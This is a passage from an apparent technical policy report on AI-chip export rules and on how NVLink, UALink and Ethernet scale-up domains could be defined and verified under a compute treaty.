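The new thresholds blocked the A800 and H800, whose computing power Nvidia had never reduced. A data-centre chip that scored just under 2,400, with a density below 3.2, fell outside both tiers, however fast its links and memory were. Under these rules, Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with much less computing power but fast links and memory. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than Nvidia's later H200.

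The 2022 rule would also have allowed a chip like the H20, because chips that scored below 4,800 could have links of any speed. But under that rule, Nvidia could instead keep the computing power and reduce the link speed. The H20 became the more attractive compromise only when the Bureau closed off that option.

The Bureau wanted to prevent buyers from pooling many weaker chips, but it had just removed its only limit on the links that make pooling practical. By the estimate above, a buyer would need about six H20s to match the computing power of one H200. Six H20s joined by fast links are a much closer substitute for an H200 than six joined by slow links.

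### Links return to the rules

In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China and certain other countries, according to a stock-market filing by Nvidia (2025). The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) reports that the government also restricted AMD's MI308. Officials were concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) later reported a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments.

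As Nvidia described it, this limit was less precise than the one of 2022 because it used an existing product as the yardstick instead of a number. The word "combination" leaves open how to judge a chip with slower memory and faster links than the H20, so a competitor would need guidance from the Bureau to know whether its chip was covered. Fortune (2025) reported that by late July the administration had already signalled that it might allow H20 sales again.

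In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went back to using published numbers. It moved exports of certain chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 in total processing performance and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

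This rule also covers interconnect bandwidth but sets no upper limit on it. Exporters must report it, along with computing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use. An independent US laboratory must then test a sample from each shipment and confirm that the chips do not exceed the reported figures.

The rule also contains the definition the commenter asked for in 2023. As before, the exporter adds the bandwidth in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, explicitly including the system's peripheral bus. The rule excludes bandwidth to other chips in the same package, which the 2022 entry did not address.

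The Bureau also had to distinguish interconnect bandwidth from memory bandwidth more carefully than it had in 2022. When chips access memory over a scale-up network, the same traffic could count as either. The Bureau requires exporters to include all such traffic in one of the two totals. Only the memory total has a limit, 6,500 GB/s, so traffic that an exporter can properly count as interconnect bandwidth does not bring a chip closer to that limit.

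| Measure | Computing power | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of October 2022 | Controlled at 4,800 or more, if the links also reach the threshold | 600 GB/s, both directions added |
| Rule of October 2023 | Controlled at 4,800 or more, or at lower scores with high density | Not counted |
| H20 requirement of April 2025 | Not mentioned in Nvidia's description | Chips that match the H20's links, memory bandwidth or a combination |
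| Rule of January 2026 | Case-by-case review below 21,000 | Reported and tested, with no maximum |

### What a limit on single chips leaves out

The 2022 threshold avoided most of the difficulties in the treaty drafts. An official did not need to know which chips belonged to a domain, whether a tray or a rack was the "host", or which network a port served. Renaming a scale-up link as Ethernet would not have changed the result, because every port counted. The manufacturer knew before production whether a design complied, and two officials with the same brochure would reach the same answer.

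The drawback of this simplicity is that the rule did not limit how many chips a customer could connect. If each chip can send 250 GB/s, a customer could connect eight of them or, with enough switches, 800 at the same speed per chip, and the total on each chip's data sheet would be the same. In its replies to comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that 3A090 and the matching entry for computers are based on the performance of a single chip. Switches largely determine how big a domain can be, but the Bureau also said that the controls were not meant for telecommunications equipment, so an ordinary network router or switch would stay outside the computer entry even if it reached the numerical thresholds.

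A limit per chip also depends on what counts as one chip. Under a cap of 600 GB/s, two half-size chips may together have twice the link bandwidth of one large chip with the same computing power. A cap in proportion to computing power would remove that advantage. If a manufacturer instead puts two pieces of silicon in one package, the 2026 definition does not count the traffic between them toward the total.

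The 50% ceiling in the January 2026 rule limits quantity only for China as a whole. For each product, exporters may send China no more than half as much computing power as they have shipped to US customers. Tang and Tran report an estimate that this would allow almost a million H200s. The rule does not limit how many chips one owner may connect.

The Bureau did have one test for groups of chips, which it introduced alongside 3A090 to control exports meant for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system with computing power of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

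A note to the definition mentioned "closely coupled compute cores", and a commenter asked whether the type of interconnect mattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the note only described a typical machine, with thousands of cores in one place joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers linked over long distances through the internet would not qualify. An inspector can apply this test with a tape measure and a list of chips, without tracing cables. But an owner could get below the threshold by spacing the racks further apart and using optical links to keep them working as one machine.

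## Nvidia's NVLink, from one server to several racks

Nvidia plans to sell systems that run several racks as one machine, so an owner would not have to invent a way to do it. NVLink joins eight chips in servers built around the H100 and 72 in the racks Nvidia now sells. The company has also announced domains of 576 and 1,152 chips, each spanning eight racks. The edge of the domain has moved from the server to the rack, and in the announced systems it falls somewhere along a row of racks.

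### From eight chips to 72

Many rules still assume the layout of the H100 server, in which the server's eight chips make up the whole NVLink domain. Each chip can send 450 GB/s to the others over NVLink. A 400 Gbit/s adapter typically gives each chip another 50 GB/s to the rest of the cluster, so the bandwidth step is a factor of 9.

Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, doubled the speed of NVLink and moved most of the chips into racks. The GB200 NVL72 has 18 compute trays with four chips each, and nine trays of NVLink switches. Nvidia shipped the first of these racks in 2024 and a successor, the GB300 NVL72, in 2025. Shainer's Nvidia article *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* gives the GB300 rack's total NVLink bandwidth as 130 terabytes per second (TB/s). That is 900 GB/s per chip each way, the same as in the GB200 rack. The newer rack's faster adapters raised outside bandwidth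 from 50 to 100 GB/s per chip, which cut the step between NVLink and outside bandwidth from 18 to 9 without changing the NVLink domain.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 still has 72 chips but doubles both the NVLink speed and the outside bandwidth. Nvidia doubled the outside bandwidth by giving each chip two 800 Gbit/s adapters, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The rack earned Nvidia nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Rubin racks were already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026).

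Eight-chip servers continue in the Rubin generation. According to Nvidia, Oracle also plans to offer the HGX Rubin NVL8, which joins eight Rubin chips over NVLink and has 6.4 terabits per second (Tbit/s) of outside bandwidth per server. A Rubin chip may therefore belong to a domain of eight or 72 chips, and its model number does not indicate which.

| System | Status in late 2026 | Chips in the domain | Inside, GB/s per chip | Outside, GB/s per chip | Bandwidth step |
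|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | Shipped | 8 | 450 | 50 | 9 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Shipped from 2024 | 72 | 900 | 50 | 18 |
| GB300 NVL72 | Shipped from 2025 | 72 | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | Planned at Oracle | 8 | 1,800 | 100 | 18 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Shipping | 72 | 1,800 | 200 | 9 |

All speeds in the table are one-way. From the H100 server to the Vera Rubin rack, bandwidth inside and outside the domain both grew fourfold, so the ratio between them returned to its original value. A rule that set the boundary where bandwidth drops, for example, at least fivefold would have correctly placed the edge of every domain in the table.

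A rule based on a fixed speed would soon be out of date. Chu and colleagues estimate that the speeds of both networks double roughly every 18 months. If that continues, a chip's scale-out links will go from 200 GB/s to more than the 450 GB/s of the H100's NVLink in less than two years.

The ratio still depends on which ports one counts. The Vera Rubin figure covers only the adapters meant for traffic between chips. Nvidia's reference design also gives each tray 800 Gbit/s for storage and user traffic, or 25 GB/s per chip, and including it lowers the ratio to 8. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace the component that provides this bandwidth with their own, so two racks with the same name may have different ratios.

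### Why the domain stopped at the rack

Chips in different trays of an NVL72 exchange data through switch chips. The GB200 rack has 18 of these, and every accelerator sends 50 GB/s to each. A switch chip therefore receives 72 times 50 GB/s, or 28.8 Tbit/s, which is its full capacity. A 73rd accelerator could join only if the others had less bandwidth. In the Vera Rubin rack, each accelerator sends twice as much in total, and there are 36 switch chips of the same capacity.

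This layout gives any two chips in the rack the same bandwidth and delay, whether or not they share a tray. It also makes the rack fairly tolerant of faults. Nvidia says administrators can replace a switch tray in the Vera Rubin rack while the rest keeps working. If traffic spreads evenly, removing one tray of nine cuts each chip's NVLink bandwidth from 1,800 to 1,600 GB/s. An inspector who measured traffic instead of reading the specification could therefore measure a different step in bandwidth on different days.

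The switches also do some of the arithmetic. In the Llama 3.1 405B exchange, passing pieces round a ring made each chip send 470 MB. If the switch does the adding, each chip sends only its own 268 MB and receives the total. Nvidia's InfiniBand switches can do this too, so in-switch addition does not separate scale-up from scale-out either.

Nvidia stopped at one rack because of the wiring. In the Blackwell generation, a pair of copper wires carries 200 Gbit/s in one direction. Each accelerator needs 36 pairs to send 7,200 Gbit/s and another 36 to receive at the same rate. For 72 accelerators that makes 5,184 pairs, which Nvidia packs into a cable "spine" at the back of the rack.

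Doubling the speed in the same way would have taken more than 10,000 cables, and Chu and colleagues report that the existing 5,000 had already caused reliability problems. Nvidia instead sends data in both directions over the same pair of wires at once. Each end receives the incoming signal mixed with its own outgoing one, and subtracts a copy of what it is sending. The copy has to be timed precisely, or the link fails. Engineers had mostly used this technique over less than 5 millimetres, and Nvidia has extended it to at least a metre. The faster signal also tolerates less loss, which makes long copper cables harder to use.

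Copper can connect adjacent racks if the cables are short enough. For data centres that could not power or cool a full GB200 rack, Nvidia offered the NVL36x2, which puts 36 of the 72 chips in each of two adjacent racks and joins them with copper. The domain was as large as the NVL72's but spanned two racks, so the rack was never an exact boundary, even for the first rack-scale product.

### One rack under the 25 Gbit/s clause

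In a GB200 NVL72, a host under MIRI's 25 Gbit/s clause could be one tray or the whole rack.

If each tray is a host, its four chips give it 7.2 TB/s (57.6 Tbit/s) of NVLink bandwidth, at 1.8 TB/s per chip with both directions added. That is about 2,300 times the limit. Counting only one direction gives about 1,150 times. A single pair of wires in the spine carries 200 Gbit/s, which is eight times the limit.

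If the whole rack is one chassis, the NVLink traffic is internal and only the scale-out ports count toward the limit. One 400 Gbit/s port is 16 times the limit. All 72 ports together carry 28.8 Tbit/s each way, the same as the one-way NVLink capacity of a single tray.

The clause therefore covers both networks without having to define the boundary between them. A rule that permitted scale-out links but restricted scale-up ones would need a much higher threshold, above the 200 GB/s that each Vera Rubin chip sends over scale-out links today and below the 450 GB/s inside an H100 server.

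### Domains of several racks

Nvidia presented its plans for larger domains at its developer conference in March 2026. The Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576 would combine eight racks, each with 72 Rubin Ultra chips, into one NVLink domain with a second layer of switches. Copper would still connect the chips to the switches in their own rack, and optical links would connect the racks. Nvidia has built a working prototype, called Polyphe, from GB200 racks.

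A photograph of the prototype shows the second layer. Ohara (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*, an article on the Japanese site ASCII, describes bundles of yellow optical cables, apparently 16 from each switch tray, running from the backs of the eight racks to an additional rack beside them. An inspector could easily see these cables. Since each rack has its own first layer of switches, unplugging the cables should leave eight domains of 72 chips.

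The capacity of the cables can't be worked out from their number, because one cable may hold many fibres. Nvidia's announcement describes the network as "all-to-all" but gives no bandwidth between racks. To match the bandwidth inside a GB200 rack, the optical links would have to carry 64,800 GB/s out of each rack, or 450 GB/s in each of 144 cables. Nvidia could save a great deal of money by providing less bandwidth.

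Where the edge falls can depend on whether the optical layer carries the full bandwidth. If it carried a quarter, every chip could still reach the other 575 over NVLink, so all 576 would form one domain under a definition based on the protocol. Under a definition based on a fall in bandwidth, the fourfold drop at the edge of each rack would not count as an edge with the fivefold test suggested above. With a threefold test it would, and the same equipment would become eight domains.

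The optical layer would also undermine limits on the cables that leave a rack, such as Lucid Computing's 1 Gbit/s cap. In an NVL576, NVLink cables would leave each rack alongside the scale-out cables, and an Ethernet limiter would not restrict the NVLink traffic. The inspectors would have to put the limiter around all eight racks, disconnect the optical layer, or build a second limiter for NVLink.

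Optics could also let an owner change which racks belong to a domain without rewiring, if the cables ran through optical circuit switches.

Nvidia's other way to enlarge the domain is a denser rack, Kyber, which would hold 144 chips. Shilov, in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, reports that its new NVLink switch keeps the present speed of 1,800 GB/s each way and allows more chips per domain. Nvidia also plans a 1,600 Gbit/s adapter for the scale-out network. With one adapter per chip, the step between NVLink and scale-out speed would again be a factor of 9, so the domain would double in size while the ratio stayed the same.

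The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) describes an NVL1152 made of eight Kyber racks. Nvidia links this design to Feynman, its chip generation scheduled for 2028. Feynman systems would come in copper and optical versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). The optical version uses co-packaged optics, in which the parts that turn electrical signals into light sit in the same package as the chip instead of in plug-in modules. This shortens the electrical path and saves power, which makes it more practical to use as many optical links as a scale-up network needs.

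These plans may slip. SemiAnalysis reports that the Kyber rack has been delayed from 2027 to 2028, according to James (2026), *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. SemiAnalysis blames problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that replaces many cables. Nvidia had also prepared a stopgap, but reportedly dropped it after customers objected.

Nvidia denies the reports, according to Tu (2026), *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* quotes the company's reply, "Our roadmap is intact", which did not address whether Kyber itself was late. Nvidia's interim chief executive said again in November that the roadmap was on track.

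The Rubin Ultra chip is in doubt too. According to reports in June, Nvidia had cancelled the version with four pieces of silicon in each package. Ohara notes that Rubin Ultra was missing from the roadmap Nvidia showed that month, and unnamed sources told him the prototypes had warped and did not work. He thinks Nvidia is now attaching the name to a simpler design. It is still unclear whether domains of several racks will arrive in 2027 or later. All of them remain plans, and the largest NVLink domain Nvidia is known to be shipping in volume has 72 chips.

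### Names that mislead

Nvidia's product names are a poor guide to the size of a domain. Until December 2025 the Vera Rubin NVL72 was called the NVL144, because Nvidia was counting pieces of silicon and each package contains two. Nvidia then went back to counting packages, and NVL144 now refers to the Kyber rack, which has 144 of them. NVL576 once meant a single Kyber rack and now means eight smaller racks. Under a treaty limit of 128 chips, the Vera Rubin NVL72 would be legal if chips meant packages and illegal if they meant pieces of silicon, so the treaty would have to define a chip.

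Nvidia also sells a "Vera Rubin POD" of 40 racks, with 1,152 Rubin chips in sixteen separate domains of 72 joined by Ethernet or InfiniBand. Nothing restricts its outside links, so it is not a pod in the sense used in verification proposals. The NVL1152 would have the same number of chips in one domain, so an inventory that listed only chips would be the same for both.

A single rack can also contain many NVLink domains. Nvidia's MGX ETL rack has the same frame, cooling and cable cartridges as the NVL72, but uses Ethernet in the spine. Nvidia says it can hold up to 256 Rubin chips in eight-chip servers. NVLink would join only the chips within each server, so a full rack would contain 32 NVLink domains. Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026) reports a claim by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo that Nvidia will use this rack for a new inference chip, the Rubin CPX, with NVLink inside each eight-chip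 tray and Ethernet between trays.

The rack can also carry a third kind of spine, which Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX uses to connect 256 inference chips directly to one another, without NVLink or switches. These links can extend between racks so that several work as one engine. A definition of scale-up that named NVLink would not cover this system, although Nvidia makes it and designed it to work alongside the NVL72.

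An imposed boundary would be easier to place here, because a limiter on every cable leaving an Ethernet-spine rack would isolate its 256 chips, however they are connected inside the rack.

### NVLink Fusion

Until 2025, NVLink connected almost only Nvidia's own chips, so an inspector could assume that Nvidia accelerators and NVLink domains would be found together. In May of that year, Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies build processors that connect to NVLink. Licensees get either the design of the NVLink interface or a small ready-made chip containing it, which they combine with their own processors. In the two main arrangements Nvidia described, a customer pairs its own main processor with Nvidia's accelerators, or its own accelerator with Nvidia's main processors.

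The first partners included MediaTek, Marvell and Alchip, which help customers design chips, and Astera Labs, which makes connection hardware. Synopsys and Cadence, which supply design software and ready-made circuit designs, also joined. Fujitsu and Qualcomm planned to connect their own main processors to Nvidia's accelerators. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Intel agreed to build processors that connect through NVLink. Arm, whose designs many server processors use, joined in November. In December, Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that Trainium4, a planned generation of its AI accelerator, would support NVLink Fusion.

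Main processors connect to accelerators through NVLink-C2C, a separate version of the link that runs over short distances inside a tray. Using an Intel or Arm processor there changes the host but adds no accelerators to the domain. With Trainium4, however, AWS's chips would exchange data through a scale-up network based on NVLink, so a list of Nvidia accelerators would leave out whole domains.

NVLink is still not an open standard. Nvidia designs the interface, supplies the switches and decides which companies may take part. Licensees can add their own processors, but they cannot change the protocol or build a compatible network without Nvidia's agreement. Nvidia's revenue from the switches and interfaces gives it a reason to keep this arrangement.

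An inspector might find that control useful. Every domain of 72 Blackwell chips needs 18 NVLink switch chips and every Vera Rubin rack needs 36, whoever made the other processors. If Nvidia reported its switch sales, a verification agency could estimate how many NVLink domains existed and look for undeclared ones. The estimate would become less certain once Nvidia sold a second layer of switches, because the same parts could then join several racks or sit in separate ones, and the agency would have to see the cables to know which. The estimate would also miss domains built with other companies' switches.

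## UALink and AMD's Helios rack

Several of Nvidia's competitors and largest customers want scale-up domains that do not depend on Nvidia's switches. In October 2024 they formed the UALink Consortium to write an open standard called Ultra Accelerator Link. AMD, Intel, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and AWS sit on its board, though AWS also plans to use NVLink Fusion. The consortium released version 1.0 in April 2025. AMD's Helios rack, the first large system to carry the UALink name, reached customers in 2026. Its accelerators exchange data through Ethernet switches, so it would be hard to classify under a rule based on protocol names.

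### How one chip reads another's memory

UALink is a protocol for memory access between accelerators. Kurtis Bowman, the UALink consortium's chairman, told the trade site Converge Digest that customers will be able to combine CPUs, accelerators and switches from different vendors. Mixing different makers' accelerators in one domain is further off. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes the standard as tailored to "homogeneous" devices, meaning accelerators of the same kind. Kalyanasundharam works at AMD and co-chairs the consortium's technical task force.

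The protocol has four layers. The transaction layer breaks requests and data into 64-byte pieces, and the two layers below it combine those pieces into larger units.

| Layer | What it does | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Issues requests and matches each one with its reply | Up to 256 bytes of data per request |
| Transaction | Packs requests, replies and data together | 64 bytes |
| Data link | Adds a header and a checksum, and resends damaged frames | 640 bytes |
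| Physical | Adds error-correcting data and sends the signal | 680 bytes |

Suppose chip A needs 256 bytes from chip B's memory. Chip A's protocol layer issues a read request, but can send it only if it holds a credit, which represents free buffer space at the receiving end. According to Cadence, a link has no credits until the receiver issues some. The transaction layer shortens the request to about 8 bytes, partly by caching recently used addresses, and places it in a 64-byte unit called a flit, which can also carry requests to other chips. The data link layer collects flits into a 640-byte frame with a checksum, and the physical layer adds 40 bytes of error-correcting data. Because of these extra bytes, a lane rated at 200 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) signals at 212.5 Gbit/s (200 × 680 ÷ 640).

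The switch repairs errors, unpacks the frame and forwards its contents according to their destination. If the damage is beyond repair, chip A resends only that frame. Chip B then reads its memory and returns the 256 bytes as four 64-byte pieces, which pass through the same layers on a separate channel for replies. In his tutorial, Kalyanasundharam sets a round-trip target of less than one microsecond. Yeluri's component estimates for APNIC add up to 942 nanoseconds (ns), excluding the time chip B's memory takes to respond.

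UALink takes its physical layer almost entirely from Ethernet, including the signalling, the procedure for starting a link and the error-correcting code. The main change is that the sender can spread data over fewer blocks of that code. Ethernet often interleaves four blocks, so a burst of errors damages each one only slightly. UALink can interleave two or use just one, which shortens the delay but makes bursts harder to repair. UALink can still use the cables and connectors that manufacturers already make for Ethernet, so an inspector who looked only at a cable probably could not tell which of the two it carried.

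Semiconductor Engineering's *Multiple AI Scale-Up Options Emerge* describes a version of UALink that runs over PCIe's physical layer instead of Ethernet's, at 128 Gbit/s per lane.

### The limits of version 1.0, and what version 2.0 added

UALink 1.0 gives each lane 200 Gbit/s, or 25 GB/s, in each direction. A link can have one, two or four lanes, and the chip designer decides how many links each accelerator has, so the standard doesn't fix the bandwidth per chip. A domain can have up to 1,024 accelerators because each one has a 10-bit identification number. The design goals allow for one to four racks, with cables shorter than 4 metres.

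Available switches support fewer accelerators than the standard allows, because a switch needs at least one lane for each accelerator. Bowman said current designs have 256 to 512 lanes, and accelerators would typically use two lanes per connection for redundancy. That allows 128 to 256 accelerators in a domain, or up to 512 with a single lane each. The smallest of these domains would match Scher and Thiergart's example of 128 chips.

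The standard calls a domain a "pod", but its pods have no deliberate limit on outside links. Kalyanasundharam notes that operators may connect several pods and that the specification does not cover how to connect them.

The consortium released version 2.0 in April 2026, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. Lanes still run at 200 Gbit/s. The main technical addition is in-network compute, which lets switches add up partial results, as Nvidia's switches already do. Bowman claims a 15% to 20% improvement for some workloads. A separate chiplet specification describes how to add UALink to an accelerator as a small, ready-made piece of silicon in the same package.

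The release also moved the data link and physical layers into their own document. According to the UALink Consortium's *Specifications*, new speeds will no longer require changes to the rest of the standard. A management specification standardises the software that configures and monitors a domain. Inspectors could use the software's records to see which accelerators share a domain, but the owner would still control the software.

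UALink hardware has lagged behind its specifications. Bowman expected chips built to version 1.0 to reach laboratories in the second half of 2026 and go on sale in 2027, and he conceded that UALink would match Nvidia's links only with version 3.0. No company appears to have started selling a UALink switch by December 2026. AMD's MI455X accelerator has native UALink ports, but Helios doesn't use them to connect accelerators to one another.

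### Inside a Helios rack

A Helios rack contains 72 MI455X accelerators in 18 trays of four, and each tray has one main processor. Six switch trays, each with two Ethernet switch chips, sit between the accelerator trays. According to the AMD white paper on the design, every accelerator has 36 links of 400 Gbit/s, three to each switch chip, for a total of 1,800 GB/s each way. AMD counts both directions and gives the figure as 3.6 TB/s. Even accelerators in the same tray communicate through the switches.

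For traffic leaving the rack, each accelerator can have two or three 800 Gbit/s adapters. Older MI355X servers connected only eight accelerators, using AMD's own links without a switch.

| System | Chips in the domain | Inside, GB/s per chip | Outside, GB/s per chip | Bandwidth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X server | 8 | 535 | 50 | About 11 |
| Helios, two adapters per chip | 72 | 1,800 | 200 | 9 |
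| Helios, three adapters per chip | 72 | 1,800 | 300 | 6 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,800 | 200 | 9 |

All speeds are one-way. The edge of a Helios domain would still meet a rule that required at least a fivefold drop in bandwidth, but only narrowly. A fourth adapter per accelerator would reduce the drop to 4.5-fold, and the edge would no longer meet the rule.

The switches could also carry traffic out of the rack. insideHPC's *HPE to Offer AMD Helios AI Rack-Scale Architecture with Ethernet* (2025) reports that the server maker HPE builds its version around Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each switch chip in the rack has 512 lanes of 200 Gbit/s. Six lanes to each of 72 accelerators use 432 of them and leave 80 idle. If a manufacturer built a switch tray with outside connectors for those lanes,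 the twelve chips could carry another 24,000 GB/s out of the rack. That is 333 GB/s per accelerator, more than its three adapters provide together.

AMD launched Helios in July 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta committed to gigawatt-scale installations, but key networking performance figures came from AMD's own simulations, according to Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026). An earlier schedule reported by The Next Web had put engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)* says AMD started shipping complete racks in the third quarter of 2026. By November, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running work on the first systems, according to Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026). There may still be only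 a small number of these early racks.

### What travels inside the Ethernet packets

AMD calls the network inside the rack UALink over Ethernet, or UALoE. When a program reads another accelerator's memory, the chip encodes the request in Infinity Fabric, AMD's own protocol, which also connected the accelerators in its older servers. The UALoE circuits then pack one or more requests into a packet, add the information needed to recover lost data, and wrap the packet in an Ethernet frame. A standard Ethernet switch forwards the frame to the destination chip, which unwraps it and carries out the requests.

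A slide in AMD's talk at the Hot Chips conference labels the same links "IFoE", presumably for Infinity Fabric over Ethernet, so AMD has associated one set of wires with three protocols.

Most of what a programmer would notice about UALink remains. All 72 accelerators can use load and store instructions on one another's memory, and data crosses only one switch. The links detect and resend damaged data, and can encrypt traffic. However, a standard Ethernet switch forwards each frame whole instead of sorting individual flits, so all the requests in a frame must go to the same chip. UALink's in-network compute also depends on a switch that can interpret UALink requests.

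Helios uses native UALink between each accelerator and its network adapters. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes three such connections per chip, each with eight lanes of 128 Gbit/s. These connections carry traffic bound for the scale-out network, while traffic within the scale-up domain travels as Ethernet.

Helios can also use native UALink switches for its internal network. Every system shown at the Computex trade fair in June used Ethernet instead (Tom's Hardware, *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, 2026), probably because the UALink switches were not ready. AMD plans a new generation of accelerators for 2027 that may need optical links, so this product line may not use native UALink over copper for long.

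### How much Ethernet costs

The consortium argues that Ethernet is a poor fit for scale-up networks. Bowman says Ethernet takes three to four times as much silicon, and therefore more power. The consortium also claims UALink's average delay is several hundred nanoseconds shorter, but Semiconductor Engineering reports that the consortium's comparison left out Broadcom's newer low-delay Ethernet designs.

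The other argument for UALink is efficiency. Kalyanasundharam gives an example with five writes of 256 bytes each. The data fills 20 flits. The five request headers take 40 bytes, the five confirmations 20 and a flow-control message 4, which together fill one more flit. Data therefore makes up 20 of 21 flits, or 95.2%. For Scale-Up Ethernet, Broadcom's scheme for the same job, Yeluri calculates 81% for a packet with one 256-byte transfer and 90.7% for a packet with five. Waiting to fill a packet improves efficiency but adds delay. The UALink figure leaves out the header and checksum on each 640-byte frame, so the real gap is a little smaller. AMD's packets have their own format, and their efficiency may differ.

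Supporters of Ethernet reply that new Ethernet designs have adopted the same remedies as UALink, including resending data over a single link, credits and shorter headers. They add that Ethernet accelerators can work with existing switches, though with some loss of speed, while UALink needs new ones. AMD says its UALoE circuits are much smaller than a full network adapter because they only handle memory traffic over short links. AMD's point addresses the complaint about silicon on the accelerator, but not the complaint about silicon in the switch.

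Yeluri's estimates suggest that the difference in delay between Ethernet and UALink depends mostly on how the Ethernet switch is designed. A round trip takes 992 ns with an Ethernet switch designed only for scale-up, about 5% longer than with UALink. With one designed for both scale-up and scale-out, it takes 1,192 ns, or 27% longer than with UALink.

Fixed delays of this kind matter mainly when a model is answering users. If 16 chips add up their partial results by swapping running totals in pairs, the exchange takes four rounds. Each round is 25 ns slower with the dedicated Ethernet switch and 125 ns slower with the dual-purpose one, which adds 0.1 or 0.5 microseconds to the exchange. The larger delay would use 5% to 12.5% of the 4 to 10 microseconds that Xu and colleagues budgeted for a fast service, which is noticeable but would not stop the chips from working as one machine.

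Helios is probably closer to the slower case. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) estimates the cost of a scale-out network for 32,000 accelerators based on the same Tomahawk 6 family that HPE uses inside the rack. This also makes switch sales a poor guide for inspectors, because a Tomahawk 6, unlike an NVLink switch, could be in either network.

### What happens to a rule that names a protocol

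If a treaty defined a scale-up domain as a set of accelerators joined by NVLink or UALink, the owner of a Helios rack could argue that the rack falls outside the definition, because its 72 accelerators communicate over Ethernet carrying Infinity Fabric and its only native UALink leads to the network adapters. AMD's white paper would not settle the argument. Most of it describes UALoE as the scale-up network, but its closing paragraph assigns UALoE to scale-out and RDMA to scale-up. Adding UALoE to the treaty's list would close this gap only until another manufacturer used a different name, and adding Ethernet would also cover the scale-out networks of most large clusters.

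A treaty limit on Ethernet could break up a Helios rack while leaving an NVL72 intact. Suppose inspectors required a limiter on every Ethernet link leaving a compute tray. The limiters would not affect NVLink traffic in an NVL72, but they would also slow the scale-up links in a Helios rack, because those are Ethernet links that leave the tray. Even accelerators in the same Helios tray would lose their fast connection, which runs through the switch trays, and would have to communicate through their shared main processor at no more than 128 GB/s each way.

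Memory access and bandwidth each put the boundary between scale-up and scale-out at the edge of the Helios rack, which is more sensible than the result of a test based on protocol names. Accelerators in the rack can access one another's memory directly, but they use message passing beyond it, where bandwidth also falls at least sixfold.

Software can still move that edge inwards. AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) describes virtual pods, isolated groups of accelerators that the operator creates by reconfiguring the network, and the UALink standard also has this feature. An owner could divide a rack into nine groups of eight, declare nine small domains and later combine them again without recabling. A rule on domains would therefore have to cover what software could restore, as the American chip rule of 2022 did for link speeds, and inspectors would have to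 count every accelerator the hardware could connect.

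## Ethernet used both inside and between racks

Helios is one of several systems that use Ethernet for links that engineers once expected to be special-purpose. Ethernet also joins the racks in the largest AI clusters, so the same kinds of port, cable and switch can now be used both inside and outside a scale-up domain. Intel's Gaudi 3 chip has 24 identical Ethernet ports, and only the server's wiring determines which of them belong to the scale-up network. Microsoft's Maia 200 has a single Ethernet network that reaches 6,144 chips, and Microsoft calls all of it scale-up.

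### What ordinary Ethernet lacks

Ethernet can connect almost any two machines, but it sometimes loses data. A switch with full buffers discards packets it has no room for, and the sender resends them only after the receiver detects a gap or an acknowledgement fails to arrive. This delay is tolerable when loading a web page, but a chip reading another chip's memory has to wait for the data, and in tensor parallelism the rest of the group waits with it.

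Scale-up versions of Ethernet handle packet losses on each cable separately. In link-level retry, the sender numbers its packets, and if packet 2 arrives damaged, the device at the other end of the cable immediately requests it again. The sender resends packet 2 and everything after it. Credit-based flow control, as in UALink, prevents most losses from full buffers.

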